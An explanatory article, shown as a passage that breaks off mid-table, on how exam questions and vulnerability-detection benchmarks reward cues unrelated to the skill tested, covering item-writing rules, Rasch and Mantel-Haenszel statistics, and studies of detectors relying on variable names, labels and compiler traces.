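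The skill of spotting these cues is called *test-wiseness*. *An Analysis of Test-Wiseness* (Millman, Bishop and Ebel, 1965) gave the standard definition, which is the capacity to use the features and format of a test, or the situation in which people take it, to get a high score. This capacity is logically independent of knowing the subject. Some test-wise strategies, such as budgeting time or ruling out absurd options, work on any exam, and the rest exploit the habits of a particular question writer.

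Test makers usually have an editor check questions against a list of rules and fix those that break them. *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) compiles 31 such rules from textbooks and research. Under these rules, writers should keep options about equal in length, make every option fit the grammar of the question, and avoid words like "always" and "never", which students learn to associate with wrong answers. They should also make sure that one question doesn't give away the answer to another. Sorrells and Britton cite an estimate from Katz's group that 25% of SAT questions leaked information this way.

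Haladyna and Downing (2004), in *Construct-Irrelevant Variance in High-Stakes Testing*, explain why test makers can't solve the problem by writing a longer exam. Random errors, such as lucky guesses, tend to average out over many questions, but the errors they discuss are systematic. A student who gains from the longest-option trick on every tenth question will gain from it twice as often on a test twice as long. Besides wording, their sources of systematic error include coaching, anxiety, cheating and a heavy reading load in a test that isn't about reading. Some of these affect one student and others affect a whole class.

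Bad wording can also lower scores. Downing (2005), in *The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students*, had three raters classify the questions in four medical school exams as flawed or sound without seeing the students' results. Between 36% and 65% of the questions broke at least one rule. The flawed questions were up to 15 percentage points harder than sound ones on the same material. Across the four exams, 53% of students would have passed on the sound questions and 47% on the flawed ones. So removing flaws won't necessarily lower scores, even if some of the flaws were giving answers away.

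Editing takes little effort and needs no students, but editors find only the cues they know to look for. In the trellick question, an editor could change "an" to "a kind of" and cut option (c) to "frame for climbing plants", but the invented word would still sound like "trellis". Professionals wrote and edited the SAT questions, and students still answered many of them without the passage.

### Writing questions in families

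Another approach is to control the features of a question from the start. In *automatic item generation*, a test maker writes a template with slots, and a computer fills the slots to produce many versions. Here is a template for a school science test:

> [Mina] has a [plastic] block with [a density of 0.8 g/cm³]. What happens when she puts it in water, and why?

One version might replace Mina with Tom. Another might replace the density with "a mass of 40 g and a volume of 50 cm³", so the student has to divide mass by volume before comparing the result with the density of water.

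The psychologist Sidney Irvine worked on computer-generated tests for British Army recruits. In Irvine and Kyllonen's *Item Generation for Test Development* (2002), *radicals* are features that change a question's difficulty, and *incidentals* are surface features that do not. Having to calculate the density is a radical, while Mina's name should be an incidental. An *item family* is a set of versions that share the feature being tested and differ in features meant not to matter.

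Whether a detail is incidental depends on how students respond to it, whatever the writer intended. Changing "plastic" to "wooden" would give many students the answer, because they know that wood floats, even though the material looks like an incidental. Changing "40 g" to "43.7 g" makes the division harder for students without a calculator, though it also looks harmless. A test maker therefore has to try the versions on comparable students and see whether the supposed incidentals change the results.

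College Board, which owns the SAT, tested whether shorter reading passages make the exam easier. It gave 367 students matched questions on shorter and longer versions of the same passages, and *Are Shorter SAT Reading Passages Easier* reports that length made no meaningful difference. Some critics had assumed that the exam became easier when it went fully digital in the United States in 2024, with much shorter passages.

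College Board also compared the scores of about 90,000 students who took the paper test in autumn 2023 and the digital one in spring 2024. The scores correlated at 0.87, against 0.89 for nearly 100,000 students who took the same format twice, so students rank in much the same order on both formats. The correlation is weak evidence about difficulty, because adding 30 points to everybody's second score would leave it unchanged. The matched passages are much better evidence about difficulty, although a small effect could go unnoticed with only 367 students.

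Families make it easy to detect a cue that varies between versions, but not one built into the template. If the template always makes the right option the longest, every version will contain the same clue, and students will do equally well on all of them. Templates also create a new risk that people who have seen several versions will learn the solution as a routine.

### Predicting how hard a question will be

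With enough questions and students, a test maker can estimate how much each feature of a question contributes to its difficulty. In *Cognitive Psychology and the SAT*, construct validity requires an explanation of why some questions are harder than others, alongside the older study of how scores on different tests correlate.

Most such work starts from a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in *Probabilistic Models for Some Intelligence and Attainment Tests* (1960). The Rasch model gives each student an ability θ (theta) and each question a difficulty b, both on the same scale:

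```
P(right) = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))
```

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance is 73% if the student's ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 27% if it is one unit below. The chance depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so a question that is harder than another for one student is harder for everyone.

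The Rasch model estimates a separate difficulty for each question but doesn't explain it. Gerhard Fischer added an explanation in *The Linear Logistic Test Model as an Instrument in Educational Research* (1973), using calculus problems in which the features were the rules of differentiation that a student needed. In Fischer's model, the difficulty of question i is a weighted sum of its features:

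```
b_i = c + q_i1·η_1 + q_i2·η_2 + ... + q_ik·η_k
```

The test maker fills in the q values, which record whether, or how often, each feature occurs in the question. The model estimates the weights η (eta) from students' answers, and c sets the zero point of the scale. A true incidental should have a weight close to zero.

The table lists made-up Rasch difficulties for four invented versions of the question about the floating block. Two versions give the density, and two require the extra step of calculating it. In one version from each pair, the right option is also the longest.

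| Version | Extra step | Right option longest | Rasch difficulty | Predicted from the step alone | Predicted from both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | −0.30 | −0.65 | −0.35 |
| B | no | yes | −1.00 | −0.65 | −0.95 |
| C | yes | no | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| D | yes | yes | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Because every combination occurs once, differences between simple averages come close to the weights that Fischer's model would estimate. The versions with the extra step average 0.65 and the others −0.65, so the step has a weight of 1.3. The versions with a conspicuously long right answer average −0.3 and the others 0.3, so this clue has a weight of −0.6. With c at −0.35, the two weights predict every difficulty to within 0.05. A model that includes only the extra step is off by 0.25 to 0.35.

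The length of the right option has nearly half the weight of the extra step, although it was supposed to be an incidental. For a student of ability 0, the clue raises the chance of success from 57% to 73% on the easier question and from 29% to 40% on the harder one. To check the effect, the test maker would fit the model with and without the clue and test whether including it improves the fit by more than chance would explain.

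The design matters as much as the formula, because no statistical model can separate the effects of two features that always occur together. The extra step adds about 1.3, but the clue cancels almost half of that, so versions A and D differ by only 0.7. A test maker who had written only those two versions would naturally attribute the whole 0.7 to the extra step.

Real exams are rarely so well balanced, which is one reason the dispute over the SAT was hard to settle. In *The Prediction of SAT Reading Comprehension Item Difficulty for Expository Prose Passages*, Freedle and Kostin (1991) had tried to predict difficulty from features of existing questions. In their 1994 reply to Katz's group, they used regression, a close relative of Fischer's method, with 46 features describing the passage and 19 describing the question. Katz and Lautenschlager (1995) report in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*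 that the passage features sometimes explained more than half of the variation in difficulty, and the question features explained little. Freedle and Kostin took this as evidence that students do use the passages.

That seems right, but a student can use a passage without understanding it, for example by matching its words to those in an answer option. According to Sorrells and Britton, some of Freedle and Kostin's features measured overlap between passage and question, including shared words of this kind. Freedle and Kostin also used a stepwise analysis, in which a procedure selects the best predictors from a long list, and such procedures often pick some features by luck.

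Fischer's model can only weigh features that somebody has listed, and statistical tests often reject it because the difficulty of real questions is seldom an exact sum of a few features. The Rasch model it builds on ignores guessing, although even the weakest student has a 25% chance of guessing the answer to a four-option question. Fischer's model also uses the same weights for all students, so a clue that helps a few of them a great deal may get a small weight.

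### Comparing students with the same total score

The longest-option clue should mainly help students who have learned to look for it. A question shows *differential item functioning*, or DIF, when equally able students from two groups have different chances of getting it right. A difference in the groups' overall success rates doesn't establish DIF, because one group may know more of the subject.

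The most common test for DIF came from medicine, where Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel devised it in 1959 for studies of disease. Holland and Thayer (1988), in *Differential Item Performance and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, adapted it for exams. The analyst sorts students by total score and compares the two groups at each score level. Here are invented results for version B, with only two levels to keep the arithmetic short:

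| Total score | Coached: right | Coached: wrong | Uncoached: right | Uncoached: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 40 | 45 | 55 |
| High | 85 | 15 | 75 | 25 |

Call the four counts in a row A, B, C and D, and their total T. The Mantel-Haenszel estimate combines the rows into one odds ratio:

```
α = Σ(A·D / T) / Σ(B·C / T)
  = (60·55/200 + 85·25/200) / (40·45/200 + 15·75/200)
  = 27.125 / 14.625
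  ≈ 1.85
```

A value of 1 would mean no difference. Here, the odds of a right answer are 85% higher for coached students than for uncoached students with similar totals. The significance test gives a chi-square of 7.0, and chance would produce a value at least that large less than 1% of the time.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which developed the SAT for the College Board, converts α to its own difficulty scale by multiplying α's natural logarithm by −2.35, which gives −1.45 here. ETS treats values between −1 and 1 as negligible, and values with a magnitude of at least 1.5 as large if that magnitude is also statistically significantly greater than 1. The clue in version B would therefore count as a moderate problem, and a reviewer would probably look at the question again.

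DIF studies of the SAT have found causes that an editor might not suspect. FairTest cites Carlton and Harris (1992), who found that among students with matching scores, males did better on questions with scientific content and females did better on questions about human relations. FairTest also lists a study by Dorans, Schmitt and Curley (1988), who traced some of the DIF affecting Black students to where questions came in the test. These students were more likely to run short of time, so the content of the late questions did not cause this part of the DIF.

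A question can show differential item functioning (DIF) and still be fair. If one class has studied density and another has not, a question about density should show a difference between them. The statistic identifies questions with odd results, but people still have to decide what caused them.

In a 1987 passage quoted by FairTest, the ETS researcher William Angoff pointed out that this procedure is partly circular, because analysts usually match students by their scores on the same test whose questions they are checking. If half the questions contain the longest-option clue, coached students will have inflated totals, and the analyst will compare them with uncoached students who know more. The clue will then look weaker than it is, and the sound questions will seem biased against coached students. A clue that runs through the whole test could disappear from the results.

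The analyst also has to choose the groups in advance. If every student knows the trick, or if those who know it are spread evenly between the groups, the question will show no DIF.

### Separating students, questions and occasions

Generalizability theory does not require named groups. Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues (1972) set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. It treats the questions in an exam as a sample from all the questions that the test maker might have asked, and the day of the exam as a sample from many possible days. The theory then estimates how much scores vary for each reason. If every student answers every question on every occasion, the variance of a single score X has seven parts:

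```
σ²(X) = σ²(p) + σ²(i) + σ²(o) + σ²(pi) + σ²(po) + σ²(io) + σ²(pio,e)
```

Here p, i and o stand for persons, items and occasions. The first three terms measure differences between students overall, between easy and hard questions, and between good and bad days for everyone. σ²(pi) is large if different students find different questions hard, and σ²(po) is large if some students do better on Monday and others on Tuesday. σ²(io) covers questions that are harder for everyone on one day than on another. The last term covers everything left over, including chance.

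To find out how well an exam ranks students, the analyst compares the variance between persons with the variance that could change their order:

```
Eρ² = σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + σ²(pi)/n_i + σ²(po)/n_o + σ²(pio,e)/(n_i·n_o)]
```

Here n_i is the number of questions and n_o the number of occasions. The result, the generalizability coefficient, runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the four variances are 4 for persons, 6 for persons by items, 1 for persons by occasions and 9 for the remainder. Ten questions on one day give a coefficient of 0.62. Twenty questions on one day raise it to 0.70, and ten questions on each of two days raise it to 0.72. Two days give the higher coefficient because a student's bad day affects all twenty questions in a single sitting.

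Shavelson, Baxter and Gao (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, applied this to practical tasks in school mathematics and science. The choice of tasks was the largest source of error. A child who did well on one experiment often did badly on the next, so a reliable score required many tasks.

A large person-by-item variance can be a sign of cues, since a clue in one question helps only the students who notice it. It can equally mean that students have studied different topics, and it doesn't show which feature of a question is responsible. *A Framework of Construct-Irrelevant Variance for Contextualized Constructed Response Assessment* addresses this for written answers with an extended Rasch model that has separate terms for the question's setting, the markers' severity and the markers' sensitivity to the setting.

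Test-wiseness is harder to detect this way. A student who spots clues in most questions, on any day, will consistently outscore an equally knowledgeable student who doesn't. The formula includes that advantage in σ²(p) along with real ability, so a test full of clues can have a high coefficient. The flawed medical questions Downing studied had little effect on the exams' reliability, even though they changed who passed.

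A test maker can avoid this by varying the clue on purpose. Every student gets some questions whose right answer is conspicuously long and some without that clue, and the analysis includes the clue as a further source of variance. If the interaction between student and clue has a large variance, some students gain much more from the clue than others, and their rank in the exam depends partly on how many such questions it contains.

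## Do vulnerability detectors learn the flaw or the traces around it?

Until recently, most automated vulnerability detectors were classifiers. Researchers train a classifier on thousands of functions labelled "vulnerable" or "secure", adjusting it until its answers match the labels. Any feature that tends to occur with one label helps, even if it has nothing to do with the flaw. The detector may therefore come to depend on a programmer's favourite variable names or, in a binary, on patterns left by the compiler. Most of the evidence about what such detectors learn comes from source code.

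### High scores from counting words

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, tested whether a classifier could detect vulnerabilities without seeing the order of the words in the code. They reduced each function to counts of how often each word appears, which can't show whether a length check comes before or after a copy. They then trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, on three popular datasets. The whole process took 30 minutes on a laptop.

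They measured success mainly by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines *precision* and *recall*. Precision is the share of flagged functions that are labelled vulnerable, and recall is the share of functions labelled vulnerable that the detector flags. The last column below gives the F1 score a detector would get by flagging every function, calculated from the share labelled vulnerable.

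| Dataset | Labelled vulnerable | Word counts only | Best published detector | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

The BigVul result is the most striking. On Devign, a detector that flagged everything would beat the word counts and come close to the best published score, so the F1 scores there mostly show how little anyone had achieved. On DiverseVul, the word counts were nearly useless, so the best detector must have used something more, though not necessarily the flaws.

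BigVul's labels are another reason for suspicion, because its makers labelled every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable, including functions that a programmer had merely tidied up at the same time. Two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours reviewing 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets, and found real vulnerabilities in 39 from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul. A perfect detector of real flaws would therefore flag only about 39% of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, and its F1 score could not exceed about 0.56. A detector that scores 0.96 must also reproduce most of the wrong labels, which it can't do by finding flaws.

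Risse and colleagues also judged that none of the 151 functions with real flaws contained enough information on its own to show that it was vulnerable. For example, one function in the TensorFlow machine-learning library divides by a number its caller supplies and crashes if that number is zero, but a reader who can't see the callers can't tell whether they could pass zero. For 82 of 90 "secure" functions, the researchers could invent a surrounding program that made the function vulnerable.

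This standard is strict. It would not count `read_name` as identifiably vulnerable, because the function's callers might reject long names, yet most reviewers would want to look at it. A function can contain good evidence of a flaw without proving that the flaw exists. Still, the finding makes it hard to explain near-perfect scores on isolated functions by analysis of the code.

A detector could score well on BigVul using word counts alone, without understanding code. The researchers call such accidental correlations the only plausible explanation for the published scores, but concede that they have not proved the detectors use them.

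*Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (Rahman, Ceka and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence, because it changes the suspected clues and measures the effect on three detectors built on language models for code. Renaming variables at random made little difference. But when the new names were common in training functions with the opposite label, F1 scores on BigVul fell from 0.36–0.38 to as low as 0.18. In one function with a memory leak, such names cut a detector's estimated probability of a vulnerability from 95% to 23%.

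Calls to library functions had a larger effect. Rahman and colleagues inserted calls typical of the opposite label where they would never run. Scores on BigVul fell to about 0.10, while inserting other code that never runs hardly changed them. A detector for binaries could also learn to rely on these calls, because the names of imported library functions usually remain after stripping.

If the researchers had tested only random renaming, they would have concluded that the detectors did not rely on names. A new build is similarly undirected, because the compiler changes whatever its settings require, whether or not a detector depends on it.

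### Functions paired with their fixes

Changing the clues shows whether a detector depends on them, but testing whether it responds to the flaw requires the patched twin, which is the same function after the fix. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) built a large set of these twins as part of PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions. They removed duplicates and made the labelling stricter, for example by counting a function as vulnerable if it was the only one the security fix changed. They also put older fixes in the training set and the newest in the test set.

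StarCoder2, a model with seven billion parameters, had an F1 score of 0.68 when trained and tested on BigVul, but only 0.03 when trained on BigVul and tested on PrimeVul. Training it on PrimeVul raised its PrimeVul score only to 0.18. BigVul seemed easier partly because 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in its test set also appeared in its training set, identical except for spacing.

PrimeVul contains 5,480 pairs, and the two members of a pair have at least 80% of their text in common. A detector gets credit for a pair only if it flags the vulnerable function and clears the patched one. These are some of the results on the 564 test pairs:

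| Model | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called secure | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul | 2.3% | 8.2% | 88.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5, trained on PrimeVul | 1.2% | 5.3% | 91.0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5, asked to reason in steps | 6.2% | 4.8% | 83.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4, asked to reason in steps | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| Random guessing | 22.7% | 26.2% | 26.4% | 24.7% |

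GPT-4 probably had some sensitivity to the fixes, although Ding and colleagues conclude that it could not outperform guessing. Their conclusion holds for the first column, but a coin toss would give the two functions in a pair different answers half the time, and GPT-4 did so for only 21% of pairs. Within that 21%, it labelled both functions correctly in about 73 pairs and both incorrectly in about 47. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. In the other 79% of pairs, the fix made no difference to GPT-4's answer, which is a poor result.

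Missing context may explain some of these failures. If a function looks dangerous both before and after a fix because the input omits its callers, labeling both versions vulnerable is understandable. Ding and colleagues recommend giving models more of the surrounding program.

The scores are out of date, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, but researchers still use the pairs. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how language models treat warnings from conventional analysis software, uses 187 of them on the grounds that a model that really reasons about code should flag one version and clear the other. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) uses them to compare detectors that look up similar past vulnerabilities before answering.

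### Edits that keep the flaw and edits that remove it

Real patches often change several things at once. Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025, *Are We Learning the Right Features?*) wrote a tool called VIPer to make smaller, more controlled changes automatically. They worked with SARD, a collection of mostly small test programs maintained by the US standards agency NIST. Comments in the programs mark each flaw and its repair. From 22,080 files, they selected the 6,525 that contain one of the ten most frequent types of flaw.

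VIPer first turns a program into a graph that links statements by the flow of data and control. It then searches the graph for a rule that defines the flaw. For one kind of buffer overflow, the rule is

```
LEN_d < n
```

where LEN_d is the size of the destination buffer and n is the number of bytes the program copies into it. In one SARD sample, the programmer reserves 10 bytes for ten integers and then copies all ten, which takes 40 bytes on most machines. VIPer makes four edited versions:

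```
original       buffer 10 bytes, copy 40 bytes   vulnerable
flaw kept      buffer  9 bytes, copy 40 bytes   vulnerable
flaw kept      buffer 10 bytes, copy 41 bytes   vulnerable
flaw removed   buffer 40 bytes, copy 40 bytes   safe
flaw removed   buffer 10 bytes, copy 10 bytes   safe
```

A detector that has learned the rule should keep its classification after the first two edits and change it after the last two. Das and colleagues wrote similar rules and edits for the other types of flaw, checked 363 of the files by hand, and trained five published detectors on SARD. Three of these (DeepWukong, ReVeal and DeepDFA) work on graphs of the program, while LineVul and SySeVR work mainly on its text.

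On average, about 2% of the edits that kept the flaw changed a detector's verdict. Edits that removed the flaw left about 84% of the "vulnerable" verdicts unchanged. The table gives the share of flaw-removing edits that changed each detector's verdict, which would ideally be 100%.

| Flaw removed | DeepWukong | ReVeal | DeepDFA | LineVul | SySeVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer too small for the copy | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
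| Copy one byte too long | 5% | 20% | 49% | 0% | 21% |
| Memory released twice | 0% | 31% | 17% | 0% | 92% |
| Memory used after release | 1% | 36% | 12% | 0% | 44% |
| Write before the start of a buffer | 35% | 5% | 3% | 0% | 9% |
| Call to a risky input function | 100% | 0% | 22% | 0% | 100% |

VIPer's edits never changed LineVul's prediction, so LineVul scored perfectly on edits that kept the flaw and zero on edits that removed it.

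SySeVR's two highest figures are hard to interpret. It changed its verdict after 92% of the edits that stopped memory from being released twice, but also after 36% of the edits that left this flaw in place, so its verdicts may simply have been unstable. For risky input functions, the researchers could not find suitable substitutes, so they made no edits that kept the flaw. Without such edits, it is unclear whether SySeVR and DeepWukong responded to the removal of the flaw or to the different function name.

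The 2% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because a detector that ignores numbers will always pass a test that changes a 10 to a 9. For the same reason, it will fail when the 10 becomes a 40.

Some detectors appear to have learned to treat impossible conditions as a sign of repair. Das and colleagues added a line that does nothing, such as `if (0==1) return;`, to the start of each function. ReVeal's recall fell by 21 percentage points and DeepWukong's by 29, while DeepDFA, which uses only data flow, was unaffected. ReVeal and DeepWukong apparently learned the association from 326 SARD files in which programmers had repaired a flaw by putting the dangerous code behind an impossible condition such as `if(5!=5)`. A compiler would normally delete such a condition, so this clue would seldom reach a binary, but the result shows that a detector can learn the habits of the people who made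 its dataset.

All five detectors learned from SARD, whose artificial programs probably exaggerate the problem. But the researchers also found that ReVeal reacted to the same meaningless lines in a dataset of real code.

Recompiling a program also leaves the flaw in place. A detector that behaves like LineVul would get a perfect score on a test containing only recompiled vulnerable functions, even though its predictions don't depend on the flaw at all.

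### How much a binary reveals about its compiler

Binaries also contain clues that source code does not. To set an ARM register to zero, for instance, a compiler can emit an instruction that moves a zero into it or one that combines the register with itself, and compilers differ in which one they tend to use. Thousands of such choices give each compiler's output a recognisable style that remains after stripping.

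*Compiler Provenance Recovery for Multi-CPU Architectures Using a Centrifuge Mechanism* (Otsubo, Otsuka and Mimura, 2022) summarises the early work on identifying compilers. In 2010, Rosenblum and colleagues told three compiler families apart with 92% accuracy. A year later they distinguished 18 combinations of family, version and optimisation level with more than 90% accuracy, but only by examining several neighbouring functions together. They had trouble identifying the version from a single function.

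Kim, Genkin and Leach (2023), in *Revisiting Lightweight Compiler Provenance Recovery on ARM Binaries*, used a very simple method. They counted how often a binary uses each register and each type of instruction, gave extra weight to rare instructions, and fed the results to a linear classifier, which adds up weighted counts and compares the total with a threshold. On 32-bit ARM binaries, it had these accuracies:

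| What the classifier had to identify | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GCC or Clang | 99.2% |
| Older or newer version of GCC | 96.6% |
| Older or newer version of Clang | 85.2% |
| One of five optimisation levels | 78.6% |
| O0 or any other level | 99.3% |

Much of the difficulty in identifying optimisation levels is in telling O2 from O3, and merging the two raised accuracy to 85.6%. These figures are for whole binaries. A short function has fewer instructions to count, so a detector that sees one function at a time would identify the function's compiler less reliably.

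Neural networks that identify compilers have also relied on irrelevant features. Kim and colleagues re-tested an earlier network that could tell GCC from Clang with 99.9% accuracy. Its training data was split into equal-sized chunks, and the 50 largest programs supplied more chunks than the other 15,875 combined. When they removed duplicates and binaries over one megabyte, its accuracy dropped to 2.1%. They blame overfitting to the large programs. That explanation seems incomplete, because a network that had learned nothing useful about small programs should still be right about half the time when choosing between two compilers. To score 2.1%, it must have systematically chosen the wrong one. Retraining on the smaller binaries brought the accuracy back to 98.5%.

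### When the compiler gives the answer away

Nobody would deliberately use the compiler to decide whether a function is vulnerable. A training procedure might, if the two happened to go together in its data. Suppose that researchers collect 100 vulnerable functions from old firmware and 100 patched versions from recent software packages. The firmware makers mostly used compiler A and the package maintainers mostly used compiler B:

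| | Compiler A | Compiler B |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 90 | 10 |
| Patched | 10 | 90 |

A detector that labels every function from compiler A vulnerable and every function from compiler B secure correctly classifies 90 functions in each row, or 180 of 200. It scores 90% without analysing the code, so it would outscore a detector that does analyse the code and is right 70% of the time.

Now the researchers compile every function, vulnerable and patched, with both compilers:

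| | Compiler A | Compiler B |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 100 | 100 |
| Patched | 100 | 100 |

The first detector now classifies 200 of the 400 functions correctly (50%). The other detector should stay near 70% if it is equally accurate on code from both compilers.

The clue remains valuable even if the detector often misreads it. If it identifies the compiler correctly 85% of the time, its expected score on the original collection is

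```
0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78
```

The second term covers the cases in which it mistakes the compiler and happens to give the right answer as a result.

Instead of compiling everything twice, the researchers could compile each vulnerable function and its patched twin with the same compiler, even if different pairs use different compilers. A detector that relies only on traces of the compiler would then label both twins the same, so it would score 50% on single functions and zero on pairs under PrimeVul's rule. This takes less work, but it does not test whether the detector can find the same flaw in another build.

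The compiler's version, the optimisation level, the processor and the operating system can all reveal the label in the same way, and balancing one does not balance the others. If A and B are balanced but most vulnerable functions are compiled at O0 and most patched ones at O2, the detector can use the optimisation level instead, which Kim's figures suggest is an even easier clue.

Researchers who build everything several times also need to keep all builds of a function, and of its twin, together in either the training set or the test set. If the O0 build of `read_name` is in the training set and its O3 build is in the test set, the detector can answer correctly by recognising the function. Ding and colleagues removed exact copies by comparing a digital fingerprint of each function's text, but that would not match two builds of one function, because their text differs.

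### What the datasets of binaries rule out

Many studies of binaries have used the Juliet suite, a set of artificial programs that forms part of SARD. *VulDec* (Grasso, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Zheng and colleagues identified four types of flaw with 90% accuracy in 2019. Schaad and Binder reported 88% accuracy in 2023 for deciding whether a binary was vulnerable. An earlier study by some of the *VulDec* researchers reached 90% on Juliet.

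The main danger in these studies is that hundreds of Juliet programs follow the same few templates. A detector can learn what the flawed and repaired versions look like, as the detectors in Das's study learned about impossible conditions. Compiling Juliet with five compilers would produce more copies of the same templates. Confusion with the compiler is a smaller worry, because Juliet normally keeps a flawed function and its repaired counterparts in one source file, so they get the same compiler settings.

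*VulDec* uses real software. Grasso and colleagues looked for compiled versions of the functions in DiverseVul in 24 open-source projects packaged by Debian, a Linux distribution. They built everything with one version of GCC at O2, for two types of processor. The share of vulnerable functions is almost the same on both (6.6% and 6.2%), so a detector gains almost nothing by recognising the compiler, the optimisation level or the processor. But the dataset can't be used to measure performance at O0 or with Clang.

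The labels are less reliable. The researchers chose one release of each project and matched its compiled functions to DiverseVul's source code by name. In a manual check, 95 of 100 pairs were correct. But a function usually keeps its name when a programmer fixes it, so the chosen release may not have contained the flaw even when the names matched.

Their system works in two stages. One language model translates assembly into C, and a second, smaller model classifies the C code as vulnerable or not. They replaced text strings with a placeholder, which removes clues such as "bad name checksum", but they did not hide function names, so this is not quite a test on stripped binaries. In one example from the Linux kernel, the first model's translation contains the expression `aiptek->newSetting.jitterDelay`. The function's name includes "JitterDelay", but machine code stores a field like `newSetting`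 as a numerical offset, without its name, so `newSetting` must have come from the model's training.

Grasso and colleagues tested the second stage on functions from projects used in its training, then on functions from three projects that were not. Only about 3% of the functions in each test were vulnerable.

| Test | Code the detector received | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar projects | original source | 0.44 | 0.18 |
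| Unfamiliar projects | C from the language model | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Unfamiliar projects | original source | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Unfamiliar projects | C from Ghidra | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Translation does not explain why recall fell from 0.44 to 0.28, because the original source of the unfamiliar projects gave the same result as the translated code. The researchers suggest that the detector relies on stylistic details peculiar to its training projects. That would fit the work on source code, but their evidence is limited because the unfamiliar projects contained only 29 vulnerable functions, of which the detector found about eight. The 95% confidence interval for recall on these projects runs from 0.12 to 0.44, so the true rate could be as high as in the familiar projects.

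In the last row, the same detector was given C code from the conventional decompiler Ghidra and found only about one of the 29 flaws, although the underlying machine code was the same. The researchers had to reassemble isolated fragments before Ghidra could read them, so this isn't a fair comparison of the decompilers. It does show how much a detector trained on human-written C depends on its input looking human-written. If detection dropped this much between two builds, researchers could easily mistake the drop for proof that the detector had relied on a build-specific cue.

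*VulDec* rules out the compiler as a clue and begins to test its detector on unfamiliar projects. To establish whether the detector responds to flaws, the researchers would have to add the patched version of each vulnerable function, compiled in the same build. An easy extra check for any dataset of binaries would be to train a classifier like Kim's to predict the vulnerability labels from counts of registers and instructions. A high score would suggest that a detector could do well on the dataset without recognizing flaws, as the word-count results did for BigVul.

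### Trained detectors and prompted models

All of these clues are most likely to mislead a detector that learns from the benchmark's own labels. In the example with compilers A and B, nothing about compiler A itself suggests a vulnerability, so a detector can learn the connection only from examples in which the two occur together. A general-purpose language model that receives one function and a question has never seen those labels, so it has no basis for connecting compiler A with the answer "vulnerable".

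When Ding and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to reason in steps, it got 6.2% of the pairs right. After they trained it on PrimeVul, with three secure functions for every vulnerable one, it got 1.2% right and called both functions secure in 91% of pairs. They concluded that the model had learned the ratio of labels rather than any pattern in the code. But the prompted version already called both functions secure in 84% of pairs, so training strengthened an existing tendency.

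A prompted model has its own biases. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 called both functions vulnerable in 72% of pairs. If a model tends to label cluttered code vulnerable, and a benchmark takes its vulnerable functions from O3 builds and its patched ones from O0, the model would score well without having learned anything from the benchmark. Researchers therefore need to balance builds across vulnerable and patched functions for prompted models too, although the risk is smaller.

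A model can also get labels from its prompt. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* gives its detectors a store of past cases drawn from PrimeVul's training set, which exposes them to labelled functions from the benchmark even if nobody has trained them on it. If most of the vulnerable cases a model retrieves came from compiler A, it could pick up an association between that compiler and vulnerability.

The larger risk for a prompted model is that it may have been trained on the test functions. PrimeVul's functions and their fixes come from public projects such as the Linux kernel, and PrimeVul itself has been public since 2024, so the companies that built the models may well have trained them on both the original code and the dataset. *Trusting the Tool* treats PrimeVul's training set as unseen data because the study does not train any models, but this only rules out exposure during the study itself.

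## What happened when language models were tested across builds?

Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed test so far of how well prompted models detect vulnerabilities when the build changes. They wanted to know whether the models reason about vulnerabilities or match patterns specific to a particular build.

The ASSEMBLAGE-DEEPHISTORY collection contains 73,610 compiled libraries from 248 open-source projects, with an average of 5.2 versions per project. The Linux libraries were compiled with GCC and Clang at optimization levels O0 to O3. The Windows libraries were compiled with MSVC, in one profile meant for debugging and another closer to a release build. The collection was released in May 2026, according to *Dataset Access*, the documentation for the larger Assemblage project behind it.

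For the benchmark, Liu and colleagues selected 329 CVEs from 55 of the projects. They identified the affected functions from each CVE's description and patch, and checked about a quarter of the records by hand. They tested three commercial models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and two smaller models that anyone can download (Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4). Stronger models have since appeared, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol, so the scores reflect what models could do in spring 2026.

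### Choosing among five functions

In the simplest experiment, a model was given five functions from one binary and had to pick the vulnerable one, so random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20. Liu and colleagues chose the other four functions for their CodeBLEU similarity to the vulnerable one and shuffled the order. They ran the experiment on original source code and on decompiled code from Ghidra, with and without the CVE description and patch.

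| What the model received | Qwen | Gemma | Opus | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code only | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
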